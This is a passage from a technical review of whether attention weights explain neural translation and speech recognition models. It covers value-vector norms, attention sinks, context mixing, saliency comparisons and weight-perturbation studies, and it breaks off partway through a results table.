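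The reference translation causes another mismatch. In the same example, the German begins with "Herr Kommissar" and the reference with "Commissioner", but the network's own translation begins with "Mr". If the first row of the attention matrix had its largest weight on "Herr", it would be right for "Mr" but would still count as an error.

Training for alignment can improve the links between words without making them better explanations of how the network translates. The best alignment head of Garg and colleagues uses later words that are not available during translation, and the rest of the network need not use its output. The adjusted scores of Zenkel and colleagues show where attention would have to go to make a known word likely, not where it went during translation. A program that copies a hyperlink into a finished translation can use either method, because it only needs to know which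 words correspond. To explain why a network produced "gentlemen", a researcher has to start with the weights it computed before producing the word, then test whether those weights affected the choice.

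## Why a large weight can carry little information

In a transformer, each attention weight multiplies a value vector, so the effect of the weight depends on the length of that vector. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.04. A weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is ten times as long. A plot of the weights would make the first position look four times as important as the second. Translation models often put large weights on tokens with very short value vectors.

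### Measuring the weight and the vector together

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the vector that each position adds. An encoder state passes through the value matrix and then through the matrix that combines the heads, and both can lengthen or shorten it. If $f(h^E_t)$ is the state after both steps, position $t$ contributes

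$$\|\alpha_{st}\,f(h^E_t)\| = \alpha_{st}\,\|f(h^E_t)\|$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. For a whole layer, they add up the vectors from all the heads before taking the length, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the network.

They first applied the measure to BERT, where many heads put large weights on a separator token that marks the end of a passage. In 2019, Clark and colleagues had suggested that this is a "no-op", a way for a head to add nothing when it has no useful contribution. The vector lengths support that idea. The more weight the separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were hardly related to their frequency, so common words contributed less than their weights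 suggest.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and linked each output word to the input position with the largest norm instead of the largest weight. The table gives alignment error rates for the best layer, averaged over five training runs, at the output step (which predicts the word) and the input step (which reads it).

| Network and step | Largest weight | Largest norm |
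|---|---|---|
| 4 heads per layer, output step | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| 4 heads per layer, input step | 29.8% | 25.0% |
| 8 heads per layer, output step | 49.3% | 43.4% |
| 8 heads per layer, input step | 38.7% | 26.3% |

Norms gave better links in every case. At the input step they also beat fast-align, at 28.4%, but not GIZA++, at 21.0%.

Norms can also help choose a layer without human links, but only at the input step. In the four-head network, the layer with the largest average norm had an error rate of 25.0% at the input step, as low as the best layer's, but 83.0% at the output step. The output-step error is probably high because the largest contributions come from a lower layer, and lower layers match the word just read. A large contribution shows that a layer adds a lot to the decoder state, but not which output word the addition relates to.

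Part of the improvement depends on how Kobayashi and colleagues scored the links. They let words link to the end-of-sentence token and counted any such link as no link. The largest weight was often on that token, so linking words by weight missed many correct links. Linking them by norm rarely had this problem, because the token's vector is short.

### Errors at the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà investigated why so much weight goes to the end of the sentence. They used the same design, a German-to-English transformer with six layers of four heads, trained on 1.9 million sentence pairs and tested on the usual 508. Three kinds of error involve the final tokens, meaning the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token:

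- a function word or content word links to a final token instead of its counterpart
- a word without a direct translation links to a final token
- the last piece of a split word links to a final token

Together, these made up 60.6% of the errors in the best layer at the output step and 38.7% at the input step. In the other errors, a function word linked to the next content word, or a word linked to some other wrong word.

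The value vectors may explain why these links are so common. The end-of-sentence token's value vector had almost zero length in every head, so a large weight on it passed almost nothing to the decoder. The encoder states of the final tokens also had consistently negative cosine similarities with those of the other tokens. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conjecture that these states contain very little information about the sentence, but did not test this.

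### How attention can reduce the influence of the source

Because softmax weights add up to 1, a head cannot simply give every source word a weight of zero. It can get nearly the same result by putting the weight on a token with a short value vector. *One Token Is Enough*, a 2026 paper on diffusion language models, explains this with the triangle inequality:

$$\Big\|\sum_t \alpha_{st}v_t\Big\| \le \sum_t \alpha_{st}\|v_t\|$$

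A head's output can be no longer than the weighted average of its value vectors' lengths. If most of the weight is on a very short vector, the output is short too, unless the others are very long.

The decoder adds this output to its own state, which contains information about the words already written. It then rescales the sum, so the relative sizes of the two parts matter. Suppose the decoder state has length 3, the value vector for "Kollegen" has length 2, and the one for the end-of-sentence token has length 0.05.

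| Weight on "Kollegen" | Weight on end token | Greatest length from attention | Share of the combined lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.805 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.245 | 8% |

When the weight moves to the end token, the decoder's own state supplies nearly all the information. Ferrando and Costa-jussà infer that the network uses such tokens to control how much it draws on the source and how much on its earlier output.

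To check this, they added noise separately to the source words and to the earlier output, and calculated how much the probability of the next word varied in each case. They also used gradients to find which earlier output words mattered most.

In the sentence where "gentlemen" depended on "ladies", "by" also depended heavily on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". The network split the name "Burtone" into three pieces. It predicted the first almost entirely from the source, while the later pieces also depended on those before them. Where predictions depended most on earlier output, the final tokens tended to get large weights, and the attention layer's output vector was short at words such as "and" and "gentlemen". These detailed measurements fit the explanation well, but they come from a single sentence.

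### Which words attend to the final tokens

Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted, across the whole test set, how often words of each type put more than half of their attention weight on the final tokens.

| Type of output word | Share attending to the final tokens |
|---|---|
| Adpositions, such as "of" and "by" | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 23.8% |
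| Adverbs | 17.3% |
| Proper nouns | 16.0% |
| Pronouns | 14.0% |
| Adjectives | 13.1% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5% |

The top of the table fits their explanation, because the choice of an English preposition often depends on an earlier word, as in "thanking ... for". The position of numbers near the bottom also fits, because numbers usually have to come from the source. But the table doesn't support the broader claim that function words are more likely to attend to the final tokens, because determiners and auxiliaries, which are also function words, do so less often than nouns. The table also doesn't measure how much each word depended on earlier output, so it is only indirect evidence for the explanation.

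The token with the short value vector can differ between training runs. It was the end-of-sentence token in four of five networks trained from different random seeds, and the final punctuation mark in the fifth. A token probably only needs to appear in nearly every sentence to serve this purpose. It is therefore not safe to assume that a particular token carries little information without checking the network's value vectors.

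### Ignoring the final tokens

If the large weights on the final tokens hide useful links, removing those weights should reveal them. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set these weights to zero and linked each output word to the input token with the largest remaining weight. The error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3% at the output step and from 29.8% to 23.5% at the input step. When they also weighted the heads, the rates fell slightly further, to 38.5% and 22.1%.

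Ignoring two tokens worked slightly better than calculating norms, which gave 41.4% and 25.0%. Much of the gain from norms in translation probably comes from discounting the same two tokens.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà take the improvement as a sign that the network still attends to relevant source words when it relies mostly on its earlier output. This seems true for only some words. Errors tied to the final tokens made up 60.6% of errors at the output step, so correcting all of them would have cut the error rate by more than half, but it fell by less than a fifth. For many of these words, the next-largest weight must also have been on a wrong word.

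### What the weights can still show

The study's title says that attention weights "fail aligning words" but "largely explain model predictions". Both claims can be true because word alignment is different from what influences a prediction. When the weight for "gentlemen" falls on the end-of-sentence token, it fails to link the word to "Kollegen", but it can still correctly indicate that little information from the source entered the decoder at that point.

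Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that cross-attention is well suited to interpreting translation models, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The weights indicate the relative influence of the source and the earlier output only if a researcher knows which value vectors are short. Otherwise, a large weight on the full stop is ambiguous. Their results also provide little evidence about whether the weights correctly rank the source words that do contribute.

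### Measuring source and earlier output directly

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measured the balance without relying on the weights alone. They write the output of a cross-attention layer, $\tilde y$, as a sum of vectors, one from each encoder state and one from the decoder's own state. The share of each vector $u_k$ depends on how close it is to the whole sum:

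$$c_k=\frac{\max\left(0,\;\|\tilde y\|_1-\|\tilde y-u_k\|_1\right)}{\sum_j\max\left(0,\;\|\tilde y\|_1-\|\tilde y-u_j\|_1\right)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the decoder's own state contributes (2.5, 0), "Kollegen" contributes (0.5, 1) and the end token contributes (0, 0). The sum is (3, 1), and the shares are 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%. The end token's share is zero however large its weight was. Unlike a norm, this measure also depends on direction, so a long vector that points away from the result has little or no share.

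Multiplying these shares through the layers gives an estimate for each source word and each earlier output word. In the cross-attention layer that aligns words best, the shares gave an error rate of 38.8% at the output step, almost the same as the rate from ignoring the final tokens.

In almost every layer, the weight on the end-of-sentence token correlated strongly with the share of the decoder's own state. This extends the earlier finding from one sentence to a test set of 1,000, but some correlation is unavoidable because the shares add up to 1 and the end token contributes almost nothing. The correlation confirms that the mechanism reduces the influence of the source, but not that the network uses it at the right moments.

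Ferrando and colleagues found that the source's share also dropped sharply when a model hallucinated, meaning that it produced a fluent translation unrelated to the source. They inserted an unknown-word token into the earlier output, which sometimes caused hallucinations, and counted a case only if the BLEU score was at least 20 without the token and at most 3 with it. In a multilingual model, the source's share was also lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The researchers suggest that the model is more likely to stop relying on the source when the earlier output is in a language it has seen little of, but they have not tested this.

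Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the predicted word and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, back to the input tokens. No credit appears or disappears on the way, so after rescaling

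$$R_s(\text{source})+R_s(\text{earlier output})=1$$

Voita and colleagues used a version that credits only positive contributions. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2 to a value, they get 75%, 25% and none of the credit. The researchers chose this version partly because including negative contributions gave patterns that did not look reasonable. That is a weak justification, since a pattern can look reasonable without describing the network accurately.

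In their English-to-French transformers, the source share fell as the translation got longer and dropped sharply when the network produced the end-of-sentence token. Networks trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, generally relied more on the source. When the earlier output came from an unrelated sentence, the source share was much lower, even if the network was given only one such word. This agrees with the hallucination results of Ferrando and colleagues. Because the two methods divide credit differently, the agreement makes both results more convincing.

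The methods seem to disagree about the end-of-sentence token in the source. Ferrando and colleagues found that it contributes almost nothing through cross-attention. Voita and colleagues found that it influences the translation more than any other source token, and suggest that the token may help the network judge how far it is from the end of the sentence.

Both findings could be correct. Voita and colleagues trace credit back to the original input token, and that token can affect other words' encoder states before cross-attention begins. Their method also passes credit through softmax, so the token may get credit for drawing weight away from other positions. Even a token with an empty value vector can have a real effect by reducing what those positions contribute. No one has tested this explanation on the two sets of networks.

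### Similar tokens in current models

An attention sink is a token that draws large weights from many positions, whatever those positions represent. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found a very strong one in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They added up the cross-attention weights in all heads and layers for 1,000 English sentences translated into four African languages. Special tokens, mainly the end-of-sentence token, received 78% to 87% of the total, and ordinary words received 9% to 17%. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, ordinary words received 17% to 20%.

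Mutisya and Mugane removed special tokens, language tags and punctuation, then rescaled the remaining weights in each row to sum to 1. This revealed a diagonal band that the sink had hidden. The filtering helps to find links between words, but it loses the information about how the weight was divided between those words and the removed tokens. Suppose one row has weights of 0.97 on the end token and 0.02 and 0.01 on two words, and another has 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. After filtering, both rows become 0.67 and 0.33, although the first may have passed on almost nothing from the source. Mutisya and Mugane did not measure value vectors, so their figures show where the weight goes but not how little the end token contributes. Ferrando and colleagues found short value vectors for the end token in another multilingual translation model.

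Sinks are also common in models without a separate encoder. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens consistently have much shorter value vectors than other tokens. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), replacing one token with an end-of-sequence token made that position the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests on the unmodified model, so whether a token becomes a sink depends on its identity as well as its position. Some sinks form only partway through a network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens whose value vectors have ordinary length in early layers but are much shorter once the tokens become sinks.

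A head's output is a better guide than its attention weights to whether the head is active. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 language models by setting the selected heads' outputs to zero and measuring accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads for a given input while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Measuring the average length of a head's output vector, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best method for 8 of the 14 models and among the best three for 13. Looking only for a large attention weight on the first token missed many inactive heads.

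Some sinks do affect the network's output, however. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and replacing these vectors with zeros changed the final image representations very little. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, and replacing these with zeros changed the representations substantially. Both kinds appear as a vertical stripe in a plot of the attention weights.

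Even the second kind may carry little information about a particular image. When Fesser and colleagues replaced such a vector with the corresponding one from another image, the result changed much less than when they swapped an ordinary vector. Much of what these sinks added was therefore the same from image to image. Norms can identify a position that contributes almost nothing, but a large norm does not show that a position contributes information about the current input.

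## Comparing attention with input saliency in speech models

Attention weights apply to encoder states, which can hold information from elsewhere in the recording. This spread of information within the encoder is called context mixing. A saliency map estimates how much each part of the original input affects an output, so comparing it with the attention matrix can reveal influences that the attention weights don't show.

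### An example of context mixing

The French words "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a listener can tell that the noun in "les livres" is plural only from the article. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues used such phrases in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) because it is clear in advance which word a recogniser must use to spell the noun correctly.

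Suppose a recogniser is about to write "livres" and puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the noun's encoder state and 0.1 on the article's. If the encoder mixed nothing, the article would supply 10% of the context vector. But suppose that 30% of the noun's state comes from the sound of the article. If $m_{tu}$ is the share of encoder state $t$ that comes from input position $u$, the total contribution of that position is

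$$\sum_t \alpha_{st}\,m_{tu}$$

For the article, this is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, nearly four times what the attention matrix suggests.

Real encoders are nonlinear, so each input frame doesn't contribute a fixed share to an encoder state. Some mixing of frames also happens before self-attention. In Whisper, according to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), each encoder position starts with information from about five neighbouring spectrogram frames. Together these cover about 65 milliseconds of sound, although the positions are only 20 milliseconds apart.

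### Masking the recording and the encoder states

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares attention with saliency in three encoder-decoders. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, transcribes English. The other two, with 474 and 878 million, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings were speeches from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

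For the saliency maps, they used a method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues presented in *SPES* (2024). It divides the spectrogram, which records the energy of the sound at each time and frequency, into small patches of similar energy. In each of 20,000 trials, it hides about half of the patches at random and measures how much the probabilities of the next token change:

$$D_s^{(n)}=\sum_w P_s(w)\,\log\frac{P_s(w)}{P_s^{(n)}(w)}$$

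Here $P_s(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at output $s$ with the full recording, and $P_s^{(n)}(w)$ is its probability in trial $n$. If the network gives "good" 0.9 and "wood" 0.1, and masking changes both to 0.5, the result is 0.37. The saliency of a patch is the average of this number over the roughly 10,000 trials that hid it. Those trials also hid other patches, but a different set each time, so their effects largely average out.

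Papi and colleagues made a second set of maps by masking encoder states instead of the spectrogram. In another 20,000 trials, they set each state to zero with a probability of 0.7. This tests only how the decoder uses the states, regardless of which part of the recording their contents came from, whereas masking the spectrogram tests the whole network from sound to token.

Computing the saliency maps for the smallest model took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the same speech took about two and a half minutes and also produced the attention weights. Attention would therefore be a much faster substitute if it gave the same results.

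To compare attention with saliency, Papi and colleagues had to remove the frequency axis from the spectrogram saliency maps, because attention weights have none. They kept the highest saliency at any frequency in each 40-millisecond step, because these models have one encoder state for every 40 milliseconds. They also normalised the attention weights frame by frame to reduce the effect of attention sinks, then calculated the correlation between attention and saliency over all pairs of output token and time step.

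### How closely attention follows saliency

The smallest model has 48 cross-attention heads. Their individual correlations with the spectrogram maps ranged from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the heads within a layer gave higher correlations, shown in the table.

| Decoder layer, heads averaged | Correlation with spectrogram saliency | Correlation with encoder-state saliency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
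| 2 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.745 |
| 6 | 0.588 | 0.693 |
| All layers | 0.577 | 0.752 |

In layer 6, no single head scored above 0.52, but averaging the heads' attention raised the score to 0.588, so the heads seem to capture complementary information. Averaging over all layers did little harm here, although it badly blurred word alignments in translation models.

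The highest correlations in the two columns, 0.588 and 0.752, come from different averages. For the same average, the correlation rises from 0.588 to 0.693 for layer 6 and from 0.577 to 0.752 for all layers. Attention therefore follows the decoder's use of encoder states more closely than the network's use of sound. Context mixing would produce this difference.

The larger models showed the same pattern. The next table uses averages over all heads and layers. It omits the largest model's results for Italian speech because two of them seem to be swapped in the paper.

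| Model and task | Spectrogram saliency | Encoder-state saliency |
|---|---|---|
| 474 million, English recognition | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| 474 million, Italian recognition | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| 474 million, English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| 474 million, Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| 878 million, English recognition | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| 878 million, English to Italian | 0.551 | 0.683 |

Papi and colleagues put the effect of context mixing at 6.6% to 16.7%. Dividing the gap between the columns by the right-hand figure gives these percentages only for the 474-million model. It gives 23% for the smallest model.

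The gap of 0.175 that Papi and colleagues attribute to mixing can't all be due to it, because the two sets of maps differ in other ways. They first had to remove the frequency axis from the spectrogram maps, and the correlation depends heavily on how this is done. On a separate set of recordings, the smallest model's attention had a correlation of 0.572 with the maps when they kept the highest saliency in each time step, but only 0.459 when they took the average. That difference of 0.113, with the same network and attention weights, is almost two thirds as large as the gap they attribute to mixing.

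### Deleting the most important parts

A deletion score tests a saliency map by measuring how the network's output changes as the highest-ranked parts of the input are removed. Papi and colleagues removed them in steps of 5% and measured the word error rate of the transcript after each step. The score is the area under the error-rate curve, in effect the average error rate over all the steps, capped at 100. A good map ranks the parts that the network needs most at the top, so the error rate rises early and the score is high.

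| Ranking used for the smallest model | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 41.2 |
| Saliency map reduced to time steps | 52.9 |
| Full saliency map, with frequencies | 91.3 |

Attention and the reduced map both rank whole time steps, so the 11.7-point difference between them reflects how accurately each identifies the important moments. The reduced map and the full map come from the same trials, so the further 38.4 points come from the full map's information about which frequencies matter at each moment. Attention cannot provide this information, because each encoder state covers all frequencies at once. More than three quarters of the gap between attention and the full map therefore comes from attention's lack of frequency detail rather than from errors in identifying the important moments.

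Removing randomly chosen time steps would also damage the transcript. Papi and colleagues give no score for random removal, so it is unclear how far above chance 41.2 is.

The score also can't test whether the matrix matches each word to the right sound. Fucci and colleagues designed it to combine the maps of all the tokens into one ranking for the sentence, because an early error in a transcript can affect everything after it. If the rows for "good" and "morning" were swapped, both words would be matched to the wrong sound, but the combined ranking and the score would stay the same. The correlation does depend on this match, so it is the more relevant result for interpreting a diagonal.

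### Does attention capture half of what matters?

Papi and colleagues' main result is that attention captures about half of input relevance. They base this on the correlations, reading values of 0.49 to 0.63 as 49% to 63% of the total. However, a correlation is not a proportion, and the usual way to turn it into one is to square it, which gives the share of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Squaring 0.588 gives about 0.35, and squaring 0.752 gives about 0.57. On this measure, attention accounts for about a third of the variation in input saliency, and for less than a quarter in Italian-to-English translation.

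The squared correlation isn't a share of relevance either. Suppose four time steps have saliencies of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and attention puts all its weight on the last. The correlation is only 0.77, and its square 0.60, even though the most important step gets all the weight. Softmax tends to exaggerate differences in this way, so the correlation may fall short of 1 partly because the weights are more concentrated than the saliencies, rather than because they favor the wrong steps.

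The comparison could also make attention look better than it is, because speech and its transcript run in the same order. A straight diagonal line across the matrix would probably also correlate with the saliency maps, although it contains no information about the network. Papi and colleagues don't report that correlation, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.588 reflects how this particular network uses its input and how much reflects the order of speech.

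The evidence supports the paper's more modest conclusion that attention is an informative but incomplete guide to what these models use, but the word "half" in its title is too precise.

### Is the saliency map a good standard?

A low correlation could also mean that the saliency map is wrong. Papi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has some error, but defend it by citing deletion scores of more than 90 for speech recognition. Those scores are for the full maps, whereas the reduced map they compared with attention scored only 52.9.

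The deletion score is also not an independent check, because Fucci and colleagues used it to choose the method's settings, such as the number of patches. They found other signs that the maps are sensible. Saliency was higher within the time span of the word being written than outside it. It peaked above 4,000 hertz for "so", where an "s" has much of its energy, and near 300 hertz for "no", as expected for an "n".

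Some tokens, however, hardly depend on the sound. Fucci and colleagues found scattered saliency for punctuation and for "years", which often follows a number that the network has already generated. The method rescales every token's saliency map to the same spread. A question mark that the network predicts from an earlier "what" can therefore contribute as much to the correlation as a word that depends on the audio, even if the question mark's map is mostly noise. Attention weights have a similar problem because every row adds up to 1.

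Noise in the saliency maps would also limit how strongly attention could correlate with them. If repeated maps of the same network correlated with each other at only 0.8, even a perfect account of the network would correlate with each map at only about 0.89. Papi and colleagues do not report computing repeated maps.

Saliency scores may be an unreliable guide to which parts of the input a speech model uses. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of a speech classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies were at least 99% accurate and almost always agreed with each other. But the 20% of the input that each copy's saliency scores ranked highest usually overlapped by less than 60% between copies, compared with about 20% for random selections. Hiding whole words gave much more consistent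 results when the task was to recognise a spoken command, but not when it was to identify the speaker.

These results don't transfer directly, because Shen and colleagues did not test Fucci and colleagues' method, and transcription depends more on words than speaker identification does. Shen and colleagues also assume that equally accurate copies of a model use the same parts of the input, but some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the copies.

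Input gradients, another kind of saliency map, have sometimes located word boundaries less accurately than attention. In *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026) measured how strongly a small change in each frame would affect the probability of each token, and used the result to locate word boundaries. On TIMIT, the average error for Whisper's large model was 55 milliseconds with input gradients and 42 with cross-attention. For OWLS-1B, another encoder-decoder, the errors were 153 and 35 milliseconds. The comparison somewhat favored attention, because Zeyer and colleagues chose the attention heads using recordings with known word times.

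However, testing timing is different from testing influence. If a network uses the article "les" to write "livres", an accurate saliency map should highlight both words, but a test of word boundaries would count the highlighted article as an error. Attention could do better on such a test because it misses the article.

### Context mixing in other speech encoders

Studies of speech encoders without a decoder mostly find that they mix information locally. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) examined three encoders that learn from recordings without transcripts. For example, they averaged the hidden states in which the previous sound was voiced and subtracted the average of those in which it wasn't. The difference is a direction in the hidden state that represents a voiced previous sound.

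The directions for the previous, current and next sounds were nearly at right angles, so one state can hold features of all three separately. The letters-to-numbers networks keep position and word apart in a similar way. The directions became weaker with distance, and tests on single states mostly failed for sounds two places away. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) also found, in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, that such encoders use a fairly short context, which grows mainly in the early layers.

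Mixing over such distances would blur an attention matrix without moving its diagonal, but some encoders do move the diagonal. Zeyer and colleagues took gradients at different depths of two encoders and compared the resulting word boundaries with the true ones. In Whisper's large model, the boundaries were on average 10 milliseconds early at the input and 13 milliseconds early at the encoder's output, so the encoder barely shifts information in time. In a streaming recogniser, which transcribes speech as it arrives, the boundaries went from 80 milliseconds early at the input to 274 milliseconds late at the encoder's output, so that encoder moves information about a word into states roughly a third of a second later.

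Attention and input saliency differ most in the reversed encoder that Schmitt and colleagues found. They traced the reversal to one encoder layer, where the output of self-attention had more than twice the magnitude of the vector carrying each frame's own content, so the reversed copy outweighed the original order. Attention therefore indicated the wrong input positions, while gradients at the input still ran forwards and correctly showed where the information came from. The gradients located word boundaries with an average error of 72 milliseconds, compared with 56 in a network that had not reversed.

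The reversal occurred in 12 of 13 training runs with different random seeds, but never when Schmitt and colleagues added a CTC loss, which trains the encoder states themselves to spell out the transcript in order. Papi and colleagues trained all their models with such losses, so they may have found less mixing than occurs in encoder-decoders trained without them. A CTC loss keeps information in order but does not necessarily keep it on time, since the streaming recogniser was also trained with one.

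For translation, one of these losses could even encourage mixing, because it trains the final encoder states to follow the translation's word order. Papi and colleagues' results are inconclusive on this point. In the 474-million-parameter model, the gap between the two correlations was larger for translating English speech than for transcribing it (0.110 against 0.073), but smaller for Italian speech (0.034 against 0.055).

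Mohebbi and colleagues took 1,000 recordings of French phrases and silenced the word, such as "les", that shows whether the phrase is singular or plural. Encoder-only recognisers became much less confident about the noun or verb that depended on that word, so their encoders must have passed information from one word to the other. The confidence of Whisper, which also has a decoder, hardly changed. It fell sharply only when they blanked out the same word in the text that the decoder had already written.

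Whisper's later encoder layers did contain some information about whether the word was singular or plural, but the decoder got the plural from an easier source, the written "les". Its cross-attention could therefore put all its weight on the sound of "livres" and miss the deciding word, even with no context mixing.

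## What happens when the attention weights are changed

Blanking out "les" in the text Whisper had already written revealed an influence that its cross-attention weights alone would not have shown. Researchers can test attention the same way, by changing a trained network's attention weights, leaving everything else alone and checking whether the output changes. If a translation model writes "house" because it attends to "Haus", it should stop writing "house" when researchers move that attention weight to another word.

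### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued from such tests that attention weights don't explain a network's output. A plot of the weights suggests that the network gave its answer because of the words with the most weight. If very different weights would have led to the same answer, the plot can't show why the network gave it, because a plot of the other weights would fit the output equally well but suggest a different reason.

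Most of Jain and Wallace's networks read a text with an LSTM in both directions, combine the hidden states into one context vector and choose a label. One network, which judged whether film reviews were positive, gave a hostile review a score of 0.01, where 0 means negative. The word "waste" stood out in the attention plot. Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that gave the same score but made "was" the most prominent word.

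They found these weights by searching for the set that differed most from the original while keeping the score within 0.01. In a simpler test, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for that review. On most datasets, the output for many texts hardly changed, even where one word had a very large weight. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving weight away from a few words changed the answer there, probably because the diagnosis depends on those words.

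Jain and Wallace acknowledge a gap in the argument. A review may contain several words that are each enough to determine the verdict, so two different sets of weights could both highlight a real reason for it.

### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights at least rank hidden states by their effect on the label. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the context vector would have shrunk in a way that never happens in training, and that alone might have changed the output.

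Removing the state with the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But the two effects were often nearly equal, even when the weights differed by 0.4, and in most cases the predicted label stayed the same. Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another until the label changed, ordering them either by weight or by gradient. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the number of texts where the gradient order changed the label with fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the weight order did.

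The results depended heavily on the encoder. When attention was applied directly to word vectors, it took far fewer removals to change the label, and the weights generally ranked words by importance at least as well as gradients did. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the decisive information over many states, so plenty remains after a few are removed.

### Would a trained network produce the other weights?

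Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had not shown that a trained network would ever produce the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights from the hidden states, with parameters it learned together with all the others, but Jain and Wallace set the weights directly and separately for each text.

The search was also easy because many different sets of weights can give the same score. Suppose the states of three words contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a score, each multiplied by its attention weight. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a total of 1.8, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, which put the largest weight on a different word. The film reviews average 179 words, so the search could adjust about 179 weights per review while keeping only one number, the score, the same.

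For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for complete networks, each with one set of parameters for all texts, that gave nearly the same outputs as the original with different attention weights. They found some, but the weights were less extreme than those from the search. One such network for film reviews performed as well as the original, and its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.41 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69.

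Such alternative weights can be much less informative about the text than the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 (out of 1) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from one of the alternative networks. So the original weights contain some information about which words matter, even if other weights can lead to the same answers.

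Researchers also tested whether the tasks need attention at all by training networks with equal weights on six classification datasets. On three of them, the score hardly fell. For example, it went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. If equal weights work as well as learned ones on a task, changing the weights will have little effect, and that result can't be extended to tasks that do need attention.

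Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Several explanations can seem plausible to people, but a faithful one has to identify what the network actually used. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention can still offer plausible explanations, but accept that their own alternative networks are a reason not to treat it as the only faithful one.

### From one label to a sequence of words

These experiments were mainly on classification, and Jain and Wallace left networks that output sequences to later work. The basic argument also applies to those networks, since it can be made for each row of an attention matrix separately. The problem of the encoder applies too, because a recurrent translation network also spreads information between its states.

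Other steps apply less well to translation. A translation model chooses from tens of thousands of words, so its choice stays the same only if that word still scores highest with the new context vector. A 20-word sentence has 20 hidden states with hundreds of entries each, so normally no second set of weights gives exactly the same context vector. Serrano and Smith warn that almost anything might change the chosen word in such a task, so a changed word is a crude sign of importance. It is more striking when the word stays the same despite large changes to the weights.

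A translation model's output may also stay the same when the attention weights are changed for a reason that doesn't apply to these classifiers. The classifiers get the text only through the context vector, whereas a decoder also has its own state, which holds the words already written. If a word doesn't change, attention may have been unnecessary at that step, which is different from two sets of weights explaining the word equally well.

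Translation as a whole clearly needs attention. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) changed the attention weights of recurrent networks for both kinds of task.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and use | Equal weights in use only | Shuffled weights in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 90.7% | 89.9% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
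| Image captions, English-German, BLEU | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

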